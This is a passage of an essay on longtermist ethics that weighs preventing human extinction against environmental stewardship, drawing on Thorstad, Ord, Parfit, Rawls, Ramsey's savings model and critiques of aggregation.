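Others want settlements soon, as insurance against catastrophe on Earth. Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation that wanted to survive had to spread into space, and Elon Musk gives survival as a main reason for going to Mars. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, objects, as Tarsney does, that settlements protect mainly against natural dangers. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, and the total risk at 1 in 6. A Mars colony that removed every natural risk would lower the total only from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. Most of the rest comes from engineered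 diseases, misaligned artificial intelligence and similar dangers, which could reach Mars too. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, because a danger would take years to travel between them, but such settlements are millennia away.

### What a silent galaxy suggests about growth

Baum has also looked to the apparent absence of other civilisations for evidence about humanity's prospects. By common estimates, a civilisation that kept expanding could fill the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's main disc is about 10 billion years old, yet nobody has seen any sign of such a civilisation. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox.

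Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question the assumption that civilisations keep growing exponentially. Human populations that grow exponentially tend to deplete their resources and then slow or crash. Some peoples, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown this way. The galaxy may look empty because fast-growing civilisations collapsed and slow-growing ones have not reached us. If so, humanity will have to slow its growth or face collapse too.

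The two acknowledge weak points in their argument. Humanity might collapse for an unrelated reason, such as an asteroid. The limits to growth might apply only to a civilisation that has already filled its solar system. Lasting exponential growth might be possible even if no civilisation has managed it. They claim only that the silence makes it more likely that humanity needs to change course.

How much the galaxy's silence should raise our estimate that fast growth always ends in collapse depends on how common intelligent life is. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is an even chance that it does. If they are also 90 per cent sure that the galaxy is otherwise empty, the silence should raise their estimate only to 53 per cent, because an empty galaxy would be silent anyway. If they are 90 per cent sure that intelligent life is common, their estimate should rise to 91 per cent. Slow growth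 could explain the silence only if it were very slow. A civilisation that spread 100 times more slowly than the fastest estimate would still fill the galaxy in 100 million years.

Frank and Sullivan suggest studying the same question with equations. Their simplest example is a species that lives on one renewable fuel, such as wood:

dE/dt = bE(1 − E/K) − aEN

dN/dt = caEN − dN

Here *E* is the stock of fuel, *N* the population and *K* the most fuel the land can hold. The fuel regrows at rate *b*, each person harvests it at rate *a*, *c* sets how much the harvest adds to the population, and people die at rate *d*. The fuel stock and the population swing up and down and then settle. If the forest settles at 20 per cent of its natural size, doubling the rate at which each person cuts wood leaves it at 10 per cent, and the land then supports 44 per cent fewer people.

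Frank and Sullivan then add a third quantity, how much the species disturbs the planet compared with natural disturbances such as volcanoes. They sketch two paths. On one, population and energy use rise until the damaged planet can no longer support them, and the population collapses. On the other, a smaller population with advanced technology levels off in time to avoid collapse. They offer this as a plan for research and have not estimated which path humanity is on.

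A 2026 follow-up to the ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, led by Celia Blanco with Haqq-Misra and colleagues, comes closer to an estimate. It gives each scenario a stock of resources that shrinks by a fixed amount every year. Civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, then restarts some decades later with part of the stock restored. In the authoritarian scenario, a stock of 400 units shrinks by 1.2 a year and lasts 333 years. Civilisation restarts 40 years later with 60 units, which last only 50 years.

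Across the scenarios, civilisation was active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. The results depended most on how fast people used resources and how much of the stock came back after a collapse. The researchers suggest that using less may matter at least as much as reducing the danger of disasters. But they chose the input values by judgement, and half of their scenarios have no random disasters. Every collapse in the model also ends in recovery, so it can help assess ways to avoid collapse but not extinction.

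### What it is worth to cut a risk

Thorstad shows that if the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the value of cutting this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Many writers assume instead that the greater the danger humanity faces, the more valuable it is to reduce it.

Call the risk per century *r* and the value of one century *v*, as in the constant-risk formula. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. Survivors get this century and everything after it, which is worth *v* / *r* in total. The gain is therefore:

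(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of life for all of humanity, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. That is an enormous benefit, but far less than the trillions of lives that people often cite.

*High risk, low reward* then tests several changes to the model that might make reducing risk more valuable. Removing a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point, is worth *fv* / *r*, so it is worth less in a more dangerous world. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk this century is worth half as much as the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, the same cut made in every century is worth only about five ninths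 as much as the present century.

Reducing the risk of catastrophe has very large value only if the risk is high now and will soon fall very low. If the risk is 20 per cent per century and later drops to 1 in 10,000, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the one whose danger lasts a weekend to spend heavily on staying alive, but the one whose danger lasts a year is so unlikely to survive that it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

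Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, for instance by uniting under common institutions. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make survival at most 20 times more important to whoever governs them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad answers that new technology creates most of the danger, and that safety research can create more. A system for pushing asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also push one towards it. (Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced artificial intelligence might bring the danger to an end.)

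These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they don't make a fall very unlikely, and even a modest chance of one matters a great deal. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be far lower than people assume. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, removing any particular danger is worth about ten times as much.

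### Two projects compared

The same formulas allow a comparison between preventing catastrophe and caring for the Earth. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. Project A halves this century's risk of extinction. Project B prevents damage to the planet that would make every later century 1 per cent worse for as long as humanity lasts. The figures below are illustrative, not taken from any published study, and give the gain in centuries of life as good as the present one.

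| Risk of extinction | A: halve this century's risk | B: prevent a lasting 1 per cent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 in every century | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 in every century | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 6 this century, then 1 in 10,000 | 833 | 83 |
| 1 in 6 for ten centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 162 | 16 |

Project A is ten times as valuable as Project B in every row where this century's risk is 1 in 6, however long the future is, because a longer future raises the value of both projects in the same proportion. A raises the chance that people reach later centuries, and B makes those centuries 1 per cent better if people reach them. A is better than B only if this century's risk is above about 2 per cent. Later risks affect how both projects compare with those that help only people alive today, such as clinics.

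A planner who doesn't know this century's risk can average over the possibilities. Most of the value comes from the second and third rows, where the future is long. A has the higher average if a world that is dangerous now and safe later is at least a seventh as likely as one that has been safe all along. Someone who takes Ord's estimate seriously will probably accept that it is at least that likely, but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may not.

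The result also depends on what the projects can achieve. Nobody knows how to halve the risk of extinction. If A cut it by only a hundredth, from 16.67 to 16.5 per cent, its gain in the third row would fall from 833 centuries to 17, well below B's 83. B is just as sensitive to how long the damage would last. If the damage lasted only 1,000 years, B's gain would fall from 83 centuries to less than a tenth of one. The loss of species would last long enough, since nature takes millions of years to replace them, but the assumption that it would make every century 1 per cent worse is a guess.

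### Different ways to improve a long future

Project B makes every later century worse by the same percentage, but lasting damage can take other forms. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord classifies these forms using a curve of the value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the value of an action is the area it adds. In the table, *T* is the number of years humanity has left, and *v*<sub>0</sub>, *v*<sub>avg</sub> and *v*<sub>end</sub> are the value of a year now, on average and at the end.

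| Type of change | What happens | Value if humanity's end date stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every later stage arrives *t* years sooner | (v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>) × t |
| Speed-up | All later progress runs *k* times as fast | (v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>avg</sub>) × (1 − 1/k) × T |
| Gain | Every later year is better by a fixed amount *g* | g × T |
| Enhancement | Every later year is better by a fixed percentage *p* | p × v<sub>avg</sub> × T |

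Settling space sooner is mostly an advancement, meaning that it brings future progress forward, and its value doesn't grow with the length of the future. Suppose humanity lasts a million years, the average year is worth 50 times as much as this one, and the final year is worth 100 times as much. An advancement of one year is then worth 99 present years, and Ord thinks that even this might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 500,000 present years. If progress also brings humanity's end forward, for example through a dangerous invention, an advancement makes the future worse, because humanity skips a year and gains none at the end.

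With the same figures, preventing a 1 per cent loss in every year is also worth 500,000 present years. But if the loss is a fixed amount equal to 1 per cent of a present year, preventing it is worth only 10,000. Which calculation better fits the loss of a species depends on where later people live. If they live on an Earth that stays much as it is, both give the same result. If most people eventually live around other stars, the loss of Madagascar's lemurs affects a shrinking share of human life, while human extinction would still end all of it. The larger the future someone expects in space, the more preventing human extinction outweighs looking after Earth.

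Ord's method works only for views on which people can add up value year by year. That includes the total view and some person-affecting views, but not the view that only the average welfare of everyone who ever lives matters. The method also leaves out rights and rules that people should not break, whatever the benefit.

### Can damage to the planet end humanity?

Projects A and B are harder to tell apart if damage to the planet could cause human extinction. Tonn points out that threats to other species also threaten people, at least indirectly, if a mass extinction would also wipe out humanity. Frank and Sullivan note that the worst mass extinction, 251 million years ago, killed about 96 per cent of species after volcanoes released huge amounts of carbon dioxide. They also cite an estimate that 75 per cent of species could be gone in 200 to 600 years at current rates of loss, though Wiens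 and Saban dispute that species are disappearing that fast.

The case against is that people are unusually hard to wipe out. They live on every continent, grow their own food and can shelter from heat. Thorstad notes that extinction might take 10 to 20 degrees of warming, which might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth, and even that might not be enough. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. In the third row of the comparison above, removing that risk completely would gain 10 centuries, against 83 for preventing a lasting 1 per cent loss. On these figures, a climate policy with more than a 12 per cent chance of preventing such a loss does more good that way than by preventing extinction directly.

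Environmental damage can also make other disasters more likely. Tonn thinks that probably few, if any, known threats could kill everyone on their own, but that an unlucky sequence of them could. In 2002, for example, an asteroid exploded over the Mediterranean. A few hours' difference would have put it over Kashmir, where India or Pakistan might have taken the explosion for a nuclear attack. Failed harvests and mass migration could make such mistakes more likely by putting governments under strain.

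Even a small indirect risk could exceed the direct one. If a hotter world made all other dangers 10% worse, it would raise a risk of 1 in 6 by 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times Ord's figure for climate change alone. An increase of less than 1% would match that figure. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is the best reason for people who care mostly about extinction to care about the climate too.

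### Recovery from smaller disasters

The priority given to preventing extinction also depends on what happens after disasters that leave survivors. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which they summarise in the EA Forum's *Summary thread*, Alexandrie and Eden compare the share of future lives a disaster destroys with the share of present lives it destroys. For extinction, both shares are 100 per cent, so their ratio is 1.

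Suppose a disaster kills 10 per cent of people. If the population recovers until it is only 1 per cent smaller than it would have been, the ratio is 0.1, and preventing extinction does ten times as much good for each present life saved as preventing the disaster. But if the population stays 10 per cent smaller forever, the ratio is again 1, and preventing extinction does no more good per life saved. The usual case for putting extinction first therefore assumes that the population would partly recover.

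Alexandrie and Eden find that standard population models give little support to the idea that population would recover after a catastrophe. If a disease kills people but leaves buildings and machines standing, only the Malthusian model, in which people have more children when each has more resources, clearly predicts recovery. If a disaster destroys people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion, none of their three models does, because each survivor has as much to live on as before and so no reason to have more children.

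This challenge is serious over a few centuries but weaker over a million years, because a 10 per cent gap lasts only if, for 40,000 generations, the smaller population has the same birth and death rates as the larger one would have had. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death over roughly two centuries, in a farming economy much like the one the Malthusian model describes. Modern families have few children for reasons that have little to do with land, so Europe's recovery may not be a good guide.

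The result also gives a reason to look after the planet, because doing so can make later disasters less damaging even when it does nothing to prevent them. Survivors who inherit good soil, fish and forests have more resources per person than before the disaster, and this is the condition that most favours recovery. A reserve of easily mined coal would help in the same way.

### Can modern industry last?

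Baum's argument assumes that people can wait thousands of years and still build spacecraft. The physicist Tom Murphy thinks they can't. In *Sustainable Timescales*, a post on his blog Do the Math, he suggests asking whether people could continue an activity for 10,000 years, about as long as farming has existed. Most modern activities fail this test because they use up resources within centuries.

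Murphy then applies a harder test: whether an activity could continue for hundreds of thousands or millions of years while other species adapt to it. Plants and animals carry enough genetic variation to cope with conditions their ancestors met in the past few million years, such as ice ages. They are not prepared in this way for pesticides, motorways or microplastics. Murphy concludes that modern industry is incompatible with a healthy living world, and expects that if people survive, they will live much more modestly.

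One reader of the blog uses metals to illustrate the problem. If people recycle 90 per cent of a metal after each use, only about 10 per cent is left after 22 rounds. Better recycling delays this but doesn't prevent it. With 20 years between rounds, it takes about 4,600 years to reach the same point at a recycling rate of 99 per cent, and about 46,000 years at 99.9 per cent. After that, people have to mine poorer ores or gather scattered metal, and both take a great deal of energy.

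Murphy has a strong case that industry cannot continue at its present scale on its present resources, but that doesn't mean no industry can last. Sunlight will supply energy for as long as Earth is habitable, and a smaller economy could use some of it to recover metals. It is unclear whether such an economy could also leave room for wild species, and Murphy answers that question too quickly.

If Murphy is right, the industrial period may be humanity's only chance to leave Earth, so anyone who wants to settle space would need to act soon or give up the idea. Preventing extinction would still matter, because a population of 10 million people, each living to 100, adds up to 100 billion lives over a million years, about 12 times the number of people alive today.

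### When people who are never born don't count

The comparison of projects A and B used the total view. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Whether this moves priority from preventing extinction to stewardship depends on the version of the view.

In this example, the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, and people alive today have 40 years left on average. Gains are again measured in centuries of life as good as the present one.

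| Whose welfare counts | A: halve this century's risk | B: prevent a lasting 1 per cent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might live (the total view) | 833 | 83 |
| Everyone who does live, but extinction is no loss to people never born | 0.03 | 83 |
| Only people alive today | 0.03 | 0.003 |

In the middle row, B is more than 2,000 times better than A, because a ruined planet will harm any people alive in the year 500,000, but people who never exist lose nothing. This is the view of someone who feels strongly that we should not leave a ruined planet to future people, but has no strong feeling about whether there are any future people.

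The bottom row is closer to a strict person-affecting view. On such a view, the non-identity problem means that damage to the planet is hardly worse for anyone beyond the next few generations, and A is better again. Halving a 1 in 6 risk saves nearly 700 million of today's people in expectation, although A's gain looks tiny beside 833 centuries. Baum and colleagues add that extinction can matter more than this even on such views, because many people alive today care about what happens after they die.

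Person-affecting views therefore favour stewardship over preventing extinction only if they count harm to later people, whoever those people turn out to be. That position is reasonable, but it needs a separate defence because it gives up the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person.

### Nature and animals for their own sake

The philosopher Holmes Rolston (2007), in *The Future of Environmental Ethics*, argues that living things also have a good of their own, apart from their usefulness to people. He thinks the usual goal, sustainable development, treats Earth only as a resource and protects the environment only where damage would hold back the economy. His alternative is a sustainable biosphere, in which people would set a minimum quality for the environment and fit the economy within that limit.

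Rolston also distinguishes the extinctions that people cause from natural ones. When a species dies out naturally, others usually evolve to take its place, and over time new species have appeared faster than old ones have vanished. But people often destroy the habitat as well, he argues, for example by turning it into parking lots, so no new species can evolve there.

The main objection is that protecting nature may harm poor people. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek, whom Rolston quotes, hold that environmental policies must never come at the expense of the poorest people alive today. Rolston agrees that the poor shouldn't bear the greatest burdens while the rich benefit. But he thinks always putting people first would leave no wild tigers in India and no wild rhinos in Africa, since there will always be hungry people near the reserves.

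If species matter for their own sake, their loss still counts after humanity is gone. In the world where the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 in every century, preventing a lasting 1 per cent loss gained only 0.05 centuries, because people would soon die out. If that loss counts for the full million years, preventing it gains 100 centuries, 200 times as much as halving the risk. Rolston's view therefore makes the strongest case for stewardship in a dangerous world. Tonn would reply that nature also needs people, because nothing else on Earth can stop an asteroid.

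Browning and Veit also look beyond people, but they care about individual animals instead of species. Animals vastly outnumber us, and people kill more of them each year than the number of humans who have ever lived, according to the summary of their chapter in the *Summary thread*. They argue that if the far future matters because so many people could live in it, the animals in it matter at least as much, unless their welfare counts for implausibly little. Many of those animals suffer, in the wild as well as on farms.

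This leads to conclusions that Rolston would resist. Protecting a forest also protects many short and painful lives. Browning and Veit want some wild populations to grow and others to shrink, and are open to using technology or genetic changes to improve animals' lives. Someone who thinks most wild lives are bad might even see the loss of a species as a benefit.

Their argument also affects the value of preventing human extinction. Baum and colleagues report that people slaughtered about 68 billion farm animals in 2012. They suggest that factory farming may cause enough suffering to make the present world's total value negative. If so, keeping the world going as it is would not obviously be good, and settlers who took factory farming to other planets would make things worse. Meat grown without animals could change these conclusions by replacing factory farming.

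Browning and Veit think the most important long-term step is probably to change people's values, so that later institutions take animals seriously. They want this to happen soon in case today's values become fixed, for example through the design of AI systems. They don't claim to know which measures would work best. Farmers can stop breeding animals for factory farms without risking permanent harm, but a mistaken attempt to shrink a wild population could wipe out a species. Their argument therefore supports ending factory farming much more clearly than intervening in the wild.

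## How much sacrifice a long horizon can justify

A planner may count later people equally and still not know how much people today should give up for them. Economists have worked on one version of this question since 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a country should save. In a simple model of growth, the answer is:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

Here *s* is the share of income to save, and *r* is the yearly return on savings. δ (delta) is the yearly discount on later welfare, which can stand for pure time preference, the yearly chance of extinction, or the sum of the two. η (eta) is how fast extra income loses value as people get richer.

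The formula comes from the Ramsey rule for discount rates. People save the right amount when the discount rate equals the return on capital, which happens when spending grows by (r − δ) / η a year. In this model all income comes from capital, so capital grows by *s* × *r* a year. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the formula. With a return of 4 per cent, δ of 0.1 per cent and η of 1, spending should grow by 3.9 per cent a year, which requires people to save 97.5 per cent of their income.

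| η | Share to save if δ is 0.1 per cent | What a household with $50,000 would live on | Share to save if δ is 0.0001 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 per cent | $1,250 | almost 100 per cent |
| 2 | 49 per cent | about $25,600 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 32.5 per cent | $33,750 | 33 per cent |

In the first row, the household's descendants would wait about 95 years before they could spend $50,000 a year again. After 200 years they would spend around $3 million a year. The world now saves a little over a quarter of its income.

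The last column uses a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, which raises the expected future from 1,000 years to a million, but the required saving barely changes. A thousand-year horizon already leads to extreme saving requirements in this model, and the model can't be applied to a much longer period because incomes can't keep growing for more than a few thousand years.

### How economists have tried to avoid the result

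Ramsey acknowledged that the rate of saving was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* reviews how later economists responded.

Kenneth Arrow treated the result as a reason to discount welfare simply because it comes later. With η at 1, the discount rate δ would have to be 3 per cent a year to bring the required saving down to a quarter of income. But Mogensen points out that even a rate of 1 per cent gives people 5,000 years from now almost no weight.

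Partha Dasgupta preferred to raise η to between 2 and 4, so that extra income for richer later people counts for less. He recognised that this creates a difficulty, because η also governs what rich people owe to poor people now. Suppose a woman spends $36,000 a year and a man spends $360. If η is 1, she should give up as much as $360 to spare him a loss of $3.60. If η is 2, she should give up as much as $18,000.

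Nicholas Stern and Brad DeLong attributed the high required saving to the model's assumption that productivity never improves unless people save. The required saving falls a good deal if technology makes later people richer anyway. Dasgupta answered that capital in the model already includes skills and natural resources as well as machines. In James Mirrlees's more realistic version, from 1967, people still save up to half their income.

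Stern and DeLong are right that nobody should treat a savings rate of 97.5 per cent as a policy target, but a more realistic model only reduces the demand to save and doesn't remove it. Parfit had a better response. He dropped the assumption that people must always do whatever produces the most welfare. Someone can then think that saving half of all income would lead to the best future without thinking that anybody has a duty to do it. This leaves open how much people do have a duty to save.

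### Why helping the poor seems to come second

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in the context of global poverty. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that well-off people should give away much of what they have to people in desperate need, and critics replied that a morality this demanding must be mistaken.

Mogensen thinks both critics and defenders of utilitarianism are wrong to use aid to the poor as their example of what it demands. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives on the total view. No donor can do nearly as much good by relieving poverty, so a consistent utilitarian should apparently neglect the poor unless helping them is the best way to improve the far future. Tyler Cowen has suggested that utilitarians may have to explain why they shouldn't move money from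 the poor to the rich, who earn higher returns on it. Mogensen reports this argument without endorsing it and notes that inequality may slow growth.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the total view. Someone who cares only about preventing miserable lives could point to infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children and affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, 10<sup>16</sup> births would include more than 30 billion cases.

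Mogensen then considers four well-known replies to the charge that utilitarianism is too demanding, and argues that each is much weaker once the far future counts.

**Favouring yourself.** Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own welfare extra weight. In Mogensen's version, an act is a duty only if it maximises this sum:

own welfare + (1/k) × everyone else's welfare

Suppose a person has a duty to die to save strangers only if at least *k* of them would be saved. If *k* is 1,000, nobody has a duty to die to save fewer than 1,000 strangers. But if there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, *k* has to be more than 100 million for a person to be free to refuse to die for a cut of one millionth of one percentage point in extinction risk. With the 10<sup>14</sup> lives of a million years on Earth, *k* has to be more than a million. A person with a *k* that high would have no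 duty to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, about the risk of driving 250 miles, to save a stranger for certain. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that people will settle other stars and create conscious computers, *k* has to exceed 10<sup>20</sup>. Nobody would then have a duty to take the small risk of dying on a drive to the supermarket, even to save billions of people.

This is a strong argument against using a multiplier, but people could limit the total cost instead. For example, they might hold that nobody has to give more than a tenth of their lifetime income to distant causes, however much good more would do. Such a cap stays the same no matter how large the future is. Its defenders have to explain why people must exceed it to save a child drowning nearby but not to slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

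Favouring people of one's own time by a fixed multiplier does little to limit the sacrifice that a very large future population could justify. If later people count for a tenth as much, as they might on Lloyd's view, 10<sup>14</sup> later lives still count as much as 10<sup>13</sup> present ones.

Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton argue that utilitarianism is demanding only because the world is in such a bad state, and that people could get on with their own lives if nobody were desperately poor. Mogensen replies that in the growth model people should save 97.5 per cent of their income, even though there is no emergency and everyone alive at the same time is equally rich.

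Liam Murphy holds that nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone did their part. This limits duties to the poor considerably. If ending a famine costs $10 billion and 1 billion people can afford to help, each owes $10, even if most of the others give nothing.

For the far future the effect is the opposite, because efforts today are worth more if later people also do their part. Savings achieve little if the next generation spends them. Halving a 1 in 6 risk of extinction this century is worth 833 centuries of human life if later generations bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000 per century, but only half a century if it stays at 1 in 6.

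Murphy's limit covers only what people do from now on, because it is meant to leave each person responsible for duties they can still carry out. It therefore does not cover past conduct that present people might complain about, such as earlier generations saving too little and building nuclear weapons.

**Counting the burdens on people who go without help.** David Sobel responds to the objection that utilitarianism demands too much. He argues that a moral theory that lets the rich keep their money is also demanding, because poor people die without their help. This is a good reply when the choice is between luxuries and malaria nets. But a utilitarian who spends everything on the far future also leaves the poor without help, and it is hard to name anyone in the far future who would have been worse off if the money had been spent on nets. Mogensen thinks utilitarianism is less plausible without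 Sobel's reply.

### Parfit's depletion case

The non-identity problem makes it difficult to name a victim, and Parfit's best-known example concerns natural resources. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a community choosing between two policies, Depletion and Conservation. Under Depletion, the community uses up its resources, and people live slightly better for the next two centuries. After that, life is much worse for many centuries than it would have been under Conservation, though still worth living.

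Like any large policy, the choice also changes who is born, because a child conceived even a month later comes from a different egg and sperm. After about three centuries, nobody alive in the community would have existed under the other policy.

Suppose welfare under Conservation stays at 100 per person, while under Depletion it is 110 for 200 years and then 50 for the next 1,000. If the population is the same size either way, Depletion gains 10 points per person for two centuries and loses 50 for the next ten, so the total loss is 25 times the gain. Yet a woman born in the ninth century of Depletion can't say the policy harmed her, because without it she would not exist, and she is glad to be alive.

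Almost everyone still thinks Depletion is the wrong choice, including Parfit, who thought the absence of a victim made no moral difference. To support this view, he compared two medical programmes. One would treat 1,000 pregnant women so that their children are born without a disability. The other would advise 1,000 women to wait a few months before conceiving, so that they have different children who do not have the disability. Only the first programme makes any particular child better off, but Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile.

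Parfit suggested that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This principle makes Depletion the worse policy in the example above. It doesn't cover policies that change how many people live, such as preventing extinction, and Parfit never found a principle that covers them and avoids all the unwelcome implications.

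The philosopher Rahul Kumar has another answer, based on rights instead of welfare. He argues that we can owe something to whoever fills a certain role, without knowing who. For example, an electrician who leaves a house with dangerous wiring wrongs whoever moves in next. The comparison to future generations isn't perfect, because the new tenant would have existed anyway and could have rented somewhere safer.

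### Rights that differ between generations

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) uses Kumar's answer in a theory on which future people already have rights, but weaker ones than living people have. Suppose people today know that climate change will badly affect the people alive in 2,000 years, and spend the money that would prevent it on trivial comforts. Floris thinks they immediately wrong those future people by ignoring claims they should have respected, even if someone else fixes the climate a century later.

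Future people have these claims because they are what Floris calls expected persons, meaning people who will probably exist. People alive now are actual persons. Floris argues that we care about expected persons only because we care about actual ones, just as the chance to teach children is valuable only because teaching them is. Floris concludes that actual persons have higher moral status, and therefore stronger rights when the interests at stake are equally serious.

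Floris would spend money on feeding people who are hungry now rather than on protecting the climate if both needs were equally serious. But a serious need in the future would outweigh a trivial one today. Floris therefore accepts that the long-term future is a key moral priority but rejects strong longtermism.

Floris's argument is weakest where it moves from the value of a possibility to the status of future people. The possibility of teaching is worth less than teaching because it may come to nothing. But Floris agrees that people harmed in 2,000 years will be actual persons when the harm reaches them, and a planner can already allow for the chance that they never exist. Lowering their status as well may count the same uncertainty twice. Floris also compares one kind of interest with another, and the argument doesn't settle what to do if feeding one hungry person now means leaving 1,000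 people hungry later.

### Justice for people who are poor now

Giving priority to basic needs is also easier to defend because living people have rights that nobody may override to make the future better. A government may not starve a province to pay for an asteroid defence, even if the expected number of lives saved exceeds the number lost.

The leading longtermists accept some limit on the sacrifice a long horizon can justify. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that the duty Greaves and MacAskill defend covers only decisions in which the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal cost is comparatively minor. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) similarly argue in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that people must do longtermist work because its benefits are large and its costs to them comparatively small. Neither argument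 supports saving 97.5 per cent of income.

Rights of this kind protect the poor, but they do little to determine how much the well-off owe. The household in the growth model could live on $25,600 without going hungry, and taxing it down to that level would not obviously violate its basic rights.

John Rawls proposed a limit on sacrifice that protects the well-off too. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what rate of saving people would agree on if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. They would want earlier generations to have saved something for them, but would not want to give up nearly everything themselves. Rawls thought they would ask little of a poor society and more of a richer one. Once a society had firmly established just institutions, it would only have to maintain them and pass them on. In his view, saving is meant to make a just society possible, so there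 is no duty to make later people as rich as possible.

Rawls's principle fits ordinary judgement far better than the growth model does. It also rules out Depletion, which nobody would accept without knowing whether they would live before or after the resources ran out. It is less helpful about catastrophes, because Rawls was thinking about how much capital to pass on, and his principle doesn't settle how much a government should pay to cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1. Schmidt and Barrett cite his discussion among works on justice between generations that deal mainly with the near to medium term. Over a million years, keeping just institutions going would also mean preserving a climate and living world that can support them, so the principle supports stewardship more than most other long-term projects.

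### Is there a duty to do the most good?

Charlotte Unruh takes a more radical position in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter of the 2025 volume on longtermism. Most proposed limits assume a general duty to do good and excuse people when the sacrifice would be too great. Unruh thinks the duty to help others is limited from the start, and that people have some freedom to choose how and when they help. On her view, someone who volunteers at a hospice needs no excuse for not working on pandemics instead.

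*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that nobody is free to let others die when saving them would take no effort. If a donor has already decided to give $1,000, and one charity would use it to save a life while another would plant flowers on a roundabout, it seems wrong to say the choice is entirely up to the donor.

Unruh's view is more convincing about large parts of a person's life, such as a career, where changing course requires a great sacrifice. It is less convincing about governments, which spend other people's money and have no personal attachment to a cause such as a hospice. The view also concerns only the duty to help. Having some freedom in how to help people doesn't excuse a company for harming them by burying poison where it will leak in 5,000 years.

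### Adding up many small claims

Nearly every argument for large sacrifices adds up small benefits to enormous numbers of people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, asks whether it is permissible to add up benefits this way. Suppose a runaway train is heading for an unconscious man, and a bystander can stop it, but doing so will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are, even if their combined inconvenience would be worse than one death. No single person suffers the combined inconvenience, and letting the man die to avoid it fails to take his claim seriously.

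Curran then describes a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund research on AI safety. The research would lower the risk of a disaster in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives in expectation.

Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients, because each of them faces almost certain death, whereas each of the 100 million would gain only a five-in-ten-million cut in risk. To test whether such a small claim can compete with such a large one, Curran imagines a man called Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Harry must cross, even though there is a tiny risk that a car will kill him. If that risk doesn't excuse Harry from saving the child, then other people's tiny risks shouldn't count against the child either, however many people face them.

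Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. The disaster will strike everyone or no one, and he can be 99.99995 per cent sure that the research would save nobody. If each person faced a separate risk, he could truthfully say that real people will die if he ignores the disaster, because about 50 extra people would then almost certainly die.

This is a serious objection for anyone who holds that view of the train. Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022) also uses such views to challenge Greaves and MacAskill's claim that strong longtermism fits plausible theories that aren't about maximising good outcomes. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* applies a similar argument to contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects.

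But the objection is too broad, because it would also count against much ordinary safety spending, such as flood barriers that will probably never be needed. Curran admits this and says some readers may take the result as a reason to go back to adding up small claims. Perhaps no consistent theory both requires us to save the man from the train and allows us to spend money on preventing disasters.

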